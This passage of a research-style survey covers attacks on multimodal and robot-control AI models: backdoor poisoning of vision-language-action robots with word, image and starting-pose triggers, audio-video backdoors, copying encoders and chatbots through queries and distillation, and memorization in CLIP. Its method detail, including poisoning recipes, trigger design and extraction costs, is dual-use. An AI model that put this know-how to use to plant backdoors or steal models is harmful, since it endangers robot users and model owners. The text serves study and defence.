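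They also tested a simpler attack, TabVLA, which makes the robot open its gripper. The attack succeeded 94.92% of the time when the trigger was the word "carefully", 88.25% when it was a red dot in the picture, and 93.5% when both were used. Nearly all of the gap between the word and the dot came from SpatialVLA, where the word worked 95% of the time and the dot 74%. On OpenVLA, the dot worked slightly more often.

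### Forcing a single movement

At lower poisoning rates, a red dot can be a much more effective trigger than a word. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) developed the gripper attack further and tested it on OpenVLA at three poisoning rates. The training set had 432 demonstrations from LIBERO's Spatial suite. The trigger appeared once the arm had lifted an object, and the attack succeeded if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

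| Poisoned demonstrations | Red circle | Word "carefully" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (about 22) | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.25% (about 5) | 99.8 | 66.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.31% (about 1) | 98.7 | 31.2 | 98.2 |

One demonstration can be enough because it contains about 120 frames, and the attacker changes the action in roughly half of them. The text results varied widely between runs. At 1.25%, the mean and standard deviation imply that the word worked almost every time in two runs and almost never in the third. At 0.31%, it worked in only one of the three runs.

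The timing of the triggers probably explains much of the difference. In a poisoned demonstration, the red circle appears when the action changes to opening the gripper. The word is in the instruction throughout, including the earlier steps, when the robot acts normally. The model therefore has to learn that the word matters only after the arm has picked something up, and a handful of demonstrations may be too few for that. In the *AttackVLA* experiments, the attacker replaced the whole action sequence, so the word didn't have to mark a particular moment.

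When the training data contained both triggers, the attack depended almost entirely on the red circle. Removing the word left the success rate at 100%, while removing the circle reduced it to 1%. This is the reverse of the backdoor modality collapse in the image editor, where text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On tasks from the Goal suite, which were not in the training data, the red circle succeeded 96.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the word.

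*BackdoorVLM* found the opposite at a similar poisoning rate, with a trigger word that nearly always worked and a small image patch that mostly failed. But that patch appeared at random places in varied photographs, while the red circle stayed in one corner of similar-looking simulated scenes. The fixed position probably made the circle easier to learn, but it also made the backdoor fragile. When Xu and colleagues moved the circle to the center of the picture, the success rate of the vision-only backdoor fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. On a physical arm, the trigger was a blue cube whose position in the picture shifted as the camera moved, and the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials.

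An attacker can also improve the visual trigger. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) adjusts the texture, position and size of a three-dimensional object so that it can redirect a robot's whole path with only 1% of the data poisoned. The popcorn container was not tuned this way, so visual triggers may be more effective than its results suggest.

### Whether robots depend mostly on vision

In *FlowHijack*, An, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe vision-language-action models as "vision-dominant" and conclude that text triggers would work poorly. Their evidence is two edited instructions given to a π0 model with no backdoor. They added "with cup" to an instruction to open a drawer, and the robot still opened the drawer. They deleted "bowl" from "put the bowl on the plate", and the robot still moved the bowl. They report no success rates for a model trained with a text trigger.

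The edits show that a clean model can cope with an extra or missing word when the scene makes the task obvious. This doesn't rule out learning a trigger word, because poisoning teaches the model a new response. A word that normally has no effect may even be a good trigger, since no clean demonstration connects it with other behavior. π0-fast, a relative of π0 that predicts action tokens, learned the trigger word "magic" better than the popcorn container in all four suites. *FlowHijack* and *AttackVLA* are compatible because An and colleagues observed how much a clean model relies on its instruction, while Li and colleagues measured how well each trigger worked after poisoning.

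The practical argument for visual triggers is stronger. An attacker can seldom add a word to an instruction that someone else types, but may be able to leave an upside-down cup on the table. An and colleagues used such a cup as one of their triggers. They assume that the attacker fine-tunes π0 and then publishes it for others to use. During training, π0 sees mixtures of noise ε and a demonstrated action sequence A:

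$$A^{\tau}=\tau A+(1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

The model learns the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise ε to the demonstrated actions A as τ rises from 0 to 1. When the trigger is present, the attacker replaces A with harmful actions, but only for τ up to 0.4. This early part determines the general course of the movement, and the unchanged later part keeps the movement smooth.

With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, the cup caused failure in 58% to 100% of trials, depending on the suite and the harmful action. Any failed task counted as a success for the attacker, and the original model already failed 1% to 15% of the time. Causing a failure is much easier than making the robot complete another task. The attack from *BadVLA* (2025) aims only at failure. When Li and colleagues tested it on three models, each failed at least 98% of the time on average, whether the trigger was a patch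 of pixels or a red mug.

### The starting pose as a trigger

Joint positions give an attacker a third channel. Guo and colleagues trained models to fail whenever the arm started in a slightly unusual pose. In the poisoned demonstrations, they reversed the sign of every movement. They found the pose with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates, mixes them and makes random changes. They selected for poses that worked as triggers in a quickly trained substitute model, left normal behavior intact and stayed close to the usual starting position.

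Guo and colleagues tested five models on five tasks with a real six-joint arm, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The pose trigger caused failure in an average of 94% of trials, compared with 67% for BadVLA and 56% for TrojanRobot, another attack with a visible trigger. In the LIBERO simulator, the averages were 82%, 82% and 79% respectively, so the pose trigger had a clear advantage only on the physical robot. They attribute this advantage to joint readings being more stable than an object's appearance on camera, which changes with lighting, viewpoint and background. But the attacks also use different training methods, so the input channel may not explain the whole gap.

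Defenses that process images can't remove a pose trigger. Compressing the camera images to 50% quality left the attack's success rate at 86% and made the robot worse at its normal tasks. The attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the robot to set the arm's starting position. Guo and colleagues imagine the attacker as a maintenance technician who calibrates the robot.

Syeda and Elmahallawy later combined an altered pose with a text tag. When the pose is present, the backdoor activates if the instruction ends with the bracketed tag DISRUPT, and the robot behaves normally if it ends with RESTORE. The poisoned data pair the same pose with both tags but with different actions, so only the tag distinguishes the two cases. In tests on SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, the backdoor activated about two-thirds of the time with DISRUPT and never with RESTORE. A version that also required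 a pattern in the image did about as well, and it activated only when all the triggers were present. The model responded to the tag itself rather than to its meaning, since phrases such as "attack now" had no effect.

These results are less direct than a test on a working robot. Syeda and Elmahallawy judged success by the first action the model predicted for recorded frames. They also gave the model the altered pose at every step, regardless of the arm's actual position, but a real arm leaves its starting pose as soon as it moves. In a second experiment, they gave OpenVLA the pose as text in the prompt, so that experiment didn't test a separate joint channel. Their demonstration on a physical arm followed a script instead of a poisoned model.

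### Sound and video

In the usual audio backdoor, described by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, the attacker adds a noise or background music to some of the training recordings and changes their labels. Experiments on audio alone can show how much poisoned data such a trigger needs and whether listeners notice it, but testing whether sound is easier to attack than another channel requires a model that takes both.

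In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared backdoor attacks on video and audio in classifiers that recognize actions in video clips. They trained a video network and an audio network separately and poisoned 10% of the data in each channel they attacked. The audio triggers were a quiet 800-hertz tone and a band of high-frequency noise. The eight video triggers included a patch, a blended pattern and motion blur.

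Hammoud and colleagues then combined the networks in two ways. In late fusion, each network scores the possible classes, and the system combines the scores. In early fusion, a new classifier learns from both networks' combined features. The table gives the range of success rates in percent.

| Attacked channel | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 71–78 | 92–94 |
| Video only | 63–75 | 98–100 |
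| Both | 99–100 | 100 |

On average, audio was the weaker channel by six or seven points under late fusion, and video was weaker by about six under early fusion. Under late fusion, the clean network's scores can outweigh the poisoned network's. If the poisoned audio network gives the attacker's class 8 and the correct class 1, while the clean video network gives them 0 and 9, the correct class has the higher total, 10 to 8.

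It isn't clear why the audio attack did better under late fusion. The video network classified 81% of clean clips correctly and the audio network only 49%, so one might expect the video network to resist an audio attack better. The typical size of each network's scores may matter more than its accuracy. The comparison is also uneven, because the video network started from pretrained weights and the audio network from scratch, and no common scale exists for comparing the strength of a tone with that of a patch. The networks were trained separately, so the two triggers never competed as they do when one model trains on both channels at once.

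Some video triggers look like ordinary faults. In video-only models, attacks using motion blur or lagging frames as triggers succeeded at least 97% of the time. A detector that checks for unusual clusters in a network's internal activity caught about a third of the clips with an added patch, but none with blur or lag. Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion as a partial defense for a company that outsources the training of its video network but trains the audio network itself.

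## Copying a multimodal model through its queries

An attacker who can't reach a model's training data may still be able to copy the model by sending it queries and training another model on the answers. Researchers have copied image encoders, a speech encoder and a model that writes radiology reports this way. No published experiment appears to compare input channels with the same number of queries, so it isn't known which channel makes a model easiest to copy. There is better evidence that detailed answers help the attacker more than labels or summaries do.

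### Queries and answers can use different channels

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes model extraction as a loop. The attacker queries the model, trains a copy, and uses what they have learned to choose more informative queries, repeating this until the query budget runs out. The survey calls the copy's agreement with the original its fidelity.

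In a multimodal model, the query and the answer can travel through different channels, as when a person uploads an X-ray and learns from the written report that comes back. Answers also vary in how much information they contain. A label chosen from ten classes contains at most 3.3 bits. A report of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 could contain up to about 1,500 bits, and a vector of 512 numbers stored at 16 bits each could contain up to 8,192. These are upper limits, since words in a report are partly predictable and a copy doesn't need every decimal place. Still, an experiment that compares image queries answered with vectors to text queries answered with labels would mostly measure the difference between the answers rather than between the input channels.

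### Copying encoders from their vectors

Some companies sell access to an encoder so that customers can build search engines or classifiers using the vectors it outputs. To copy an image encoder, an attacker sends it pictures and trains another network to output the same vectors, or vectors with the same pattern of similarities.

Copying a model through its queries can be cheap. *StolenEncoder* (2022) reports an attack on an encoder sold by the company Clarifai that took 5,000 queries and cost $16. The same method copied a CLIP encoder using fewer than 120,000 pictures, less than 0.03% of the size of CLIP's training set.

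In *Can't Steal?* (2022), training a small image encoder took 20 hours and cost $58.68, while copying it took 37 minutes and cost $11.83. At the paper's assumed prices, computing accounts for $1.82 of the copying cost, and the other $10 pays for about 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) lists lower query prices from May 2025, when Google and Microsoft charged 10 cents per thousand images. At that price, the same attack would cost less than $3.

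The savings from copying grow with the size of the original model. *SSLGuard* (2022) puts the cost of training a larger encoder at $5,713.92 and the cost of copying it at $72.49, using 50,000 pictures as queries.

Most of these comparisons measure how useful a copy is rather than how closely it matches the original. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022), the attack used 200,000 queries to copy an encoder trained on 1.2 million pictures. A clothing classifier was right 90.5% of the time with the copy and 91.9% with the original, though the two encoders may still make different mistakes.

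Speech encoders are open to the same kind of attack. In *Model Extraction Attack against Self-supervised Speech Models*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a copy to match several of the original's output representations for each audio clip. They tried different ways of choosing which clips to send and tested the copies on four speech tasks. They believed they were the first to try copying a large speech model. Their results can't be used to tell whether speech encoders are easier to copy than image encoders, because the encoders and the tasks both differ.

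### Classifiers built on public encoders

Attackers rarely have to copy a multimodal model from scratch. If a company builds its model on a public encoder, an attacker can download the same encoder and only has to copy what the company added.

Raj and Varma (2025), in *Examining the Threat Landscape*, tested this with image classifiers. The owner of each target fine-tuned a pretrained network to recognize ten kinds of object, 67 kinds of indoor scene or 256 kinds of object. The attacker sent 5,000 unrelated pictures and received only the top label for each. The attacker then trained only the last layer of the copy, a ViT-L/16 vision transformer with 303 million parameters. For the ten-class task, that layer has 10,250 parameters.

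Targets built on large transformers were easier to copy when the owner had also trained only the last layer. On the ten-class task, the copy agreed with a ViT-L/16 target on 94.3% of test pictures, but with a target built on ResNet-18, a small older network, on 73.2%. Raj and Varma conclude that foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) make owners more vulnerable to having their models copied.

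That conclusion is less well supported when the owner trains every layer. The table shows the percentage agreement for the largest network of each kind used in both experiments.

| Layers the owner trained | Target | 10 objects | 67 scenes | 256 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | ResNet-101 | 75.4 | 36.7 | 56.8 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 91.1 | 46.8 | 54.7 |
| All | ResNet-101 | 93.1 | 49.5 | 61.7 |
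| | ViT-B/16 | 91.1 | 54.0 | 57.0 |

The transformer was easier to copy on only one of the three tasks when all layers were trained. The targets' accuracy probably explains part of the original gap. On the ten-class task, the ResNet-18 target was 80.7% accurate and its copy was 83.0% accurate. The copy would have had to learn the target's mistakes to agree with it more often.

How closely the copy matched its target also depended on the attacker's starting model. A copy built on CLIP's image encoder reached 77.1% agreement with the ResNet-18 target, while one built on a ResNet-34 reached 64.5%. Vision-language models such as LLaVA use public image encoders and public language models, so an attacker may start with an advantage in both the image and text channels.

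### Copying a radiology model with everyday pictures

A model that writes chest X-ray reports is harder to copy than a classifier, because an attacker may have no X-rays to send and most words in the vocabulary never appear in a report. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADA-STEAL, an attack that needs no medical images. Its target was CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays.

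The attack starts with 500 small pictures of everyday things from a public dataset, CIFAR-100. CheXagent writes a report on each, however absurd the request, but the reports are repetitive and rarely mention disease. ADA-STEAL uses three steps to get more varied ones:

1. The attacker trains the copy on the pictures and CheXagent's reports.
2. A public language model, Zephyr-7B, writes examples of normal and abnormal X-ray findings. It doesn't see any pictures. The attacker combines these examples into new target reports, with abnormal findings 80% of the time.
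3. The attacker alters each picture so that the copy would be more likely to write the target report, then sends the altered picture to CheXagent and adds the actual answer to the training data.

The third step uses the copy's gradients, since the attacker can't compute CheXagent's. If X is the picture, M the copy, Y the target report and ℓ the loss, the change to the picture is

$$\delta=-\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_X\,\ell(M(X),Y)\big)$$

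The paper omits the minus sign, without which the change would make the target report less likely. The limit ε was 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by up to 51 steps out of 255, compared with 8 in Shadowcast. A poisoner has to hide changes from people who inspect the data, but an attacker who copies a model can send visibly damaged pictures unless the service checks them.

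In one example, an altered picture of a mushroom led CheXagent to report an enlarged heart and low lung volumes. The copy learns from this report how CheXagent writes about those findings, even though the report doesn't describe the mushroom.

The attack used 1,500 image queries in total, all with the same text prompt. Shen and colleagues tested two starting points for the copy: IDEFICS, a general vision-language model, and a version of CheXagent whose medically trained language model they replaced with an ordinary one. They compared ADA-STEAL with Knockoff, which trains on CheXagent's reports about unaltered pictures. In the table, the wording score (ROUGE-L) measures overlap with a radiologist's report, and the findings score (RadGraph) measures whether the report names the same findings and relations. MIMIC-CXR and IU X-Ray are two collections of X-rays with reports.

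| Model | MIMIC-CXR: wording | MIMIC-CXR: findings | IU X-Ray: wording | IU X-Ray: findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent (the original) | 26.5 | 20.7 | 32.2 | 26.1 |
| IDEFICS before the attack | 14.6 | 0.7 | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| IDEFICS with Knockoff | 20.2 | 12.5 | 22.9 | 14.0 |
| IDEFICS with ADA-STEAL | 23.2 | 15.6 | 29.8 | 19.4 |
| Modified CheXagent before the attack | 10.5 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
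| Modified CheXagent with Knockoff | 23.2 | 16.3 | 26.1 | 22.0 |
| Modified CheXagent with ADA-STEAL | 24.7 | 18.7 | 26.6 | 25.8 |

The copy that started from IDEFICS reached about 75% of the original's findings score on both collections. The modified CheXagent reached 90% and 99%, but it shares the original's design and apparently its medical image encoder, which a real attacker wouldn't have. The IDEFICS result is therefore the better guide to what an outsider could do. None of these scores directly measures fidelity to CheXagent, because they compare each model with radiologists.

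Most of the gain came from ordinary queries. On MIMIC-CXR, Knockoff raised IDEFICS's findings score by 11.8 points, and ADA-STEAL added another 3.1. Altering the pictures helped on its own, and adding Zephyr's examples helped further.

The findings score depended heavily on the starting pictures. In a separate test with smaller alterations (ε = 0.05), random noise scored zero on both collections, everyday pictures scored 14.1 and 22.3, and real X-rays scored only 7.9 and 10.4. Shen and colleagues had expected X-rays to set the upper limit, and they think the alterations distorted the X-rays. The test doesn't show that unaltered X-rays would make poor queries.

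Meaningless queries have worked better in text. Raj and Varma cite earlier work by Krishna and colleagues, who copied models built on the language model BERT using text unrelated to the task. But the tasks were quite different, and a model that writes long reports is harder to copy than one that gives short answers, so these results don't show that text is the easier channel for an attacker who lacks suitable data.

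ADA-STEAL also doesn't show that images are the best channel for copying CheXagent, because Shen and colleagues never varied the prompt. An attacker might get equally varied reports by asking about the heart, the lungs and the bones in turn.

### Learning how a model processes pictures

An attacker can try to learn a model's hidden design instead of copying its behavior. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) worked out how commercial vision-language models divide pictures into square patches, using only the models' wrong answers to a simple counting task.

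The model must count the rows and columns of a grid, usually six by six, whose cells each have one of eight colors. Suppose the model uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the cells are 32 pixels wide, every patch lies inside a single cell and contains no border, so the model often miscounts. If the cells are 30 pixels wide, many patches contain a border and the model does better. Accuracy therefore drops whenever the cell width is a multiple of the patch size, and the spacing between these drops reveals the patch size.

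Some services first resize every picture to a fixed size, which hides the pattern. Hu and colleagues got around this by placing the grid in the corner of a larger black canvas. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the service resizes it to S pixels and the patches are P pixels wide, the drops occur at multiples of

$$T=\frac{P\,L}{S}$$

For GPT-4o, a 448-pixel canvas gave drops every 14 pixels, so S/P = 448/14 = 32. At that ratio, the drops should be 15, 16 and 17 pixels apart on canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the measurements matched.

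The ratio alone doesn't determine S, because 448 with patches of 14 fits as well as 512 with patches of 16. To choose between the candidates, Hu and colleagues resized the test pictures to each size before sending them. If the service converts pictures to 512 pixels, resizing them to 512 beforehand should rarely change the answer. Pictures resized to 512 matched the original answers more often than those resized to any other candidate size. For example, 512 did better than 448 on 320 pictures and worse on 109, not counting ties.

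The inferred patch size was 16 pixels for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-VL, and 14 pixels for Claude 3.7, Claude 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Only the Qwen figures can be checked against published settings, because those models are open. The full procedure took about 48,000 queries per configuration, but the pattern was already visible with about 8,000, which cost $10 to $50.

Hu and colleagues used this knowledge mainly to design altered pictures that make a model name the wrong object. They computed the alterations on public models and then tried the pictures on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The table gives success rates in percent.

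| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowledge of the processing | 78.5 | 13.5 |
| Designed for GPT-4o | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| Designed for Claude 3.7 | 62.5 | 18.5 |

Knowing the processing steps added 8 points against GPT-4o and 5 against Claude. Hu and colleagues present this as a way to attack one model without fooling another. This worked when GPT-4o was the target, but pictures designed for Claude still fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as they fooled Claude.

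An attacker may gain more by learning which encoder a service uses. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* presents a method for identifying a hidden encoder from a service's behavior. If the encoder is public, the attacker has its full parameters without having to extract them. In one application, the attack identified a version of CLIP's image encoder behind a vision-language model, then altered pictures so their vectors resembled those of pictures containing harmful text.

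### Recovering a language model's output layer

An attack from 2024 recovered much more of a model's design through text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers used the last step of a language model, which multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get a score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$s=W\,h$$

If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and h has 1,024 numbers, each answer comes with a list of 50,000 scores, but all possible lists lie in a space of only 1,024 dimensions. An attacker can find the length of h by collecting more than 1,024 lists and counting how many are independent. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates. The researchers recovered W for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered the length of h and estimated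 that recovering W would cost less than $2,000.

The attack needed token probabilities, but OpenAI's service reported only the few highest. Users could bring other tokens into the reported list by raising those tokens' scores. OpenAI later stopped these adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities, and Google also changed its service.

In principle, an attacker could collect the lists of scores by sending either pictures or text, because a vision-language model uses the same W for both. But patch size affects only how the model processes pictures, so an attacker has to send pictures to find it.

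### Copying chatbots on a large scale

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies often do it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
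|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Only Moonshot's campaign, which made up about a fifth of the exchanges, included computer vision among its targets. Its work on computer use may also have involved images, since computer-use systems often read screenshots. Anthropic doesn't say how many queries contained images. The companies probably focused on coding because that was what they wanted to copy, so their focus isn't evidence that text is the weaker channel.

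In September 2026, three US agencies said that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case involved a model from its Fable or Mythos class.

Attackers increasingly target the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. DeepSeek prompted Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished response. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a campaign that began in early July. Its operators manipulated models into reproducing normally hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database.

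Obtaining a model's full reasoning is worth the attacker's effort. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports Anthropic's test of copies trained on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A copy that learned from the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one that learned from summaries solved 71.8%. This is the clearest evidence that the content of the answers matters, because both copies learned from the same model. The test doesn't measure how much changing the input channel would matter.

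### How to compare the channels fairly

Researchers have begun to compare extraction methods under equal conditions, but only within one channel. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) gives six attacks on language models the same query budget and tests the resulting copies in the same way. A comparison between channels could use the same approach.

CLIP would allow the simplest test of which channel is easier to copy, because its two encoders return vectors of the same length. A researcher could send 10,000 pictures to the image encoder and their captions to the text encoder, then train a copy of each. Both copies should have the same number of parameters and start from random values to keep the comparison fair. The researcher could then pair each copy with the original encoder for the other channel and measure how often an image search returns the same first result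 as the original pair. The researcher should repeat the test with smaller and larger query budgets, since one channel may be easier to copy with few queries and the other with many.

That test wouldn't answer the question for chatbots, where pictures and text enter the same language model. A second experiment could present the same content in both forms, such as a table of sales figures typed into the prompt or shown as a picture. Two copies would start from the same weights and learn from the same number of queries, with identical questions and answer formats, but one would learn from typed tables and the other from pictures. Testing each copy on both forms would show whether knowledge obtained through one channel carries over to the other. If it does, an attacker can use whichever channel costs less to query.

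The researcher could then repeat the experiment with one-word answers, full explanations and complete reasoning to see whether the input channel or the detail of the answer matters more. The most informative test questions would be those the original model gets wrong, because a capable copy can answer the others correctly without having learned anything from the original.

### Defenses and their costs

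The strongest reported defenses limit what an attacker can learn from text answers. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), the company says early evidence suggests that new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. As 许 describes them, there are three layers:

1. New developer accounts can't edit the earlier part of a conversation with the newest models, which blocks one way of extracting hidden reasoning.
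2. Classifiers detect attempts to extract the reasoning, such as a request to translate it into another language. They wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
3. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits and have to pay for blocked requests.

These measures require some developers to update their software, and customers still pay for legitimate requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

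OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Hiding the reasoning should make copying harder through any input channel, but the attacker can still train on the final answers.

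Other defenses apply to image queries. A radiology service could reject anything that isn't an X-ray, which would stop the mushroom pictures in ADA-STEAL but not an attacker with public X-rays. Shen and colleagues didn't test any defenses, but they note that the usual one, adding noise to a model's outputs, suits classifiers better than medical reports, which have to stay accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest protecting the patch size by varying the image processing at random or dividing pictures with convolutional layers. Random processing might make answers less consistent for ordinary users, and changing the layers would mean retraining the encoder.

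Encoder services have a more basic problem, because the detailed vector that helps an attacker is also what the customer pays for. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* found existing defenses inadequate or hard to adapt to encoders. *SSLGuard* proposes a watermark, a hidden mark that should survive copying and help the owner identify a stolen encoder. This can support a claim of theft, but it doesn't stop an attacker from using the copy privately, for instance to prepare an attempt to recover the original's training data.

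## What each encoder memorizes and what membership tests reveal

A model has memorized a training sample to the extent that leaving the sample out of training would change how the model responds to it. CLIP can match a clear photo of a giraffe with the caption "a giraffe in a field" without having trained on that pair, so a good response alone doesn't show memorization. Membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data both depend on memorization. In CLIP, wrong and vague captions increase memorization most, but the evidence that the text encoder memorizes more than the image encoder is weak. Many of the high success rates reported for membership tests on vision-language models come from flawed test sets.

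### A memorization score for CLIP

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, turned this definition into a score called CLIPMem. It compares two CLIP models: f, trained on the whole dataset, and g, trained on the same data without one pair, image I and caption T. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each model, compute the similarity s between the vectors for I and T.
2. Subtract the average similarity of I to unrelated captions t, and the average similarity of T to unrelated images i. The result is the model's alignment score, A.
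3. Subtract g's alignment score from f's.

$$A(f)=s_f(I,T)-\operatorname{mean}_t s_f(I,t)-\operatorname{mean}_i s_f(i,T),\qquad \text{CLIPMem}=A(f)-A(g)$$

The second step is there because CLIP's training also pushes unrelated images and captions apart. Suppose f gives the pair a similarity of 0.60 and g gives it 0.35, while both averages are 0.10 in both models. Subtracting both averages gives alignment scores of 0.40 and 0.15, so CLIPMem is the difference, 0.25. An easy pair would have a high alignment score in both models, so its CLIPMem would be close to zero.

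Wang and colleagues then divide each score by the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the dataset, which keeps the results between −1 and 1. Small differences between experiments may therefore come from a change in that gap.

Wang and colleagues trained one pair of models on COCO, because training a new pair for every sample would take too much compute. Both models trained on most of the data, but only f trained on 5,000 "candidate" samples, and only g trained on another group. The candidates had an average CLIPMem of 0.438. Samples that both models had trained on scored about the same as samples that neither had trained on.

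### Wrong captions increase memorization

When the team shuffled the captions of 500 candidates, the shuffled pairs scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for the correctly captioned candidates. Attackers poison CLIP with similar mismatched pairs. A likely reason for the higher scores is that general patterns don't help a model match a wrong caption, so it has to learn each pair individually.

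The most memorized samples in the ordinary data also had poor captions, such as "A person is taken in this very picture" and "I am unable to see an image above." Among the least memorized was a photo of a blue street sign whose caption gave the exact words on the sign. The pattern also appeared in a model trained only once on each of 7 million web pairs. Its average memorization score was 0.425, and one of its ten most memorized captions was an email signature ending "Sent from my Palm Pre." A larger model trained on COCO memorized slightly more than the standard one (0.457 compared with 0.438).

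An older test, Déjà Vu by Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, checks whether a model has memorized the objects in its training pictures. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the test uses a training caption to retrieve pictures from a public collection and counts how many objects from the original picture appear in them. If the caption mentions only a man on a bench, but the retrieved pictures also contain the dog and umbrella from the original more often than ordinary correlations would explain, the model has memorized something about that pair. Déjà Vu needs a public collection similar to the training data and a reliable object detector, and it doesn't measure details such as the arrangement of objects. It also doesn't show which encoder memorized the pair, because the search uses both.

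### Does the text encoder memorize more?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the text encoder memorizes more than the image encoder, mainly from a score that measures each encoder on its own. They take two variations of the same sample and measure the distance between their vectors. Training on a sample usually brings its variations closer together, so the score is the distance in an encoder trained without the sample minus the distance in one trained with it. On the candidate samples, the average score was 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder.

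The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the image variations are crops of one photo, while the text variations are the five captions that different people wrote for that photo. The captions may use different words and mention different things, so they may start further apart than the crops, which would leave more distance for training to remove. The text encoder could then get a higher score without memorizing more.

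The paper is also inconsistent about the average score of 0.209, which it attributes to the text encoder in one section and to the image encoder in the next, where it compares CLIP with DINO, an image-only model. If the second attribution is right, the image encoder's average equals the one given for text. The highest individual score is still greater for text, at about 0.73 compared with 0.65 for images, but these scores depend on the same unequal variations.

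In a second experiment, the team used Stable Diffusion to generate new images from the captions, then trained CLIP on different combinations of images and captions. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, after training one extra layer on top of the encoder.

| Images per sample | Captions per sample | CLIPMem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 original | 1 | 0.438 | 63.1% |
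| 1 generated | 1 | 0.428 | 64.0% |
| 5 generated | 1 | 0.424 | 64.6% |
| 1 original | 5 | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| 5 generated | 5 | 0.417 | 64.8% |

Varying the captions lowered memorization by 0.015 and varying the images lowered it by 0.014, a difference too small to rank the encoders. The comparison is also uneven because the team removed 6,000 wrongly captioned samples before training on five generated images, and such samples raise the memorization score. Generated images may reduce memorization partly because they fit their captions better than the originals did. In that case, the experiment would show that mismatches cause memorization, but not where the model stores it.

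Captions affect what the image encoder memorizes. Wang and colleagues compared the 500 candidates most memorized by CLIP's image encoder with the 500 most memorized by DINO and found 47 in common, about the 50 expected from two random selections of 500 from 5,000. A picture that DINO memorizes because it looks unusual may be easy for CLIP if it has a clear caption, and an ordinary picture may be hard for CLIP if its caption is wrong.

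A more direct test would be to freeze each encoder in turn and compute CLIPMem. This would show how much each encoder can memorize without assuming that crops and captions vary equally. Yang and colleagues froze the encoders this way to study poisoning and found that either one could learn most of a false link.

### Remedies

In image-only models, reducing memorization usually lowers accuracy. In CLIP, several changes reduced memorization and improved accuracy:

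- **More captions.** With five captions per picture, used equally often, CLIPMem fell from 0.438 to 0.423 and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. Picking a caption at random each time didn't improve accuracy. Captions written by GPT-3.5 worked about as well as human ones.
- **Noise in the text vectors.** The team added random noise to each caption's vector before comparing it with the image. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 lowered CLIPMem to 0.417 and raised accuracy to 65.3%. Too much noise had the opposite effect. At 1.00, CLIPMem was 0.504 and accuracy 51.9%.
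- **Removing memorized samples.** Removing the 100 most memorized COCO samples and retraining improved accuracy. Somewhere between 400 and 800, removing memorized samples became worse than removing random ones, probably because the wrong captions were gone and the remaining samples were unusual but useful.

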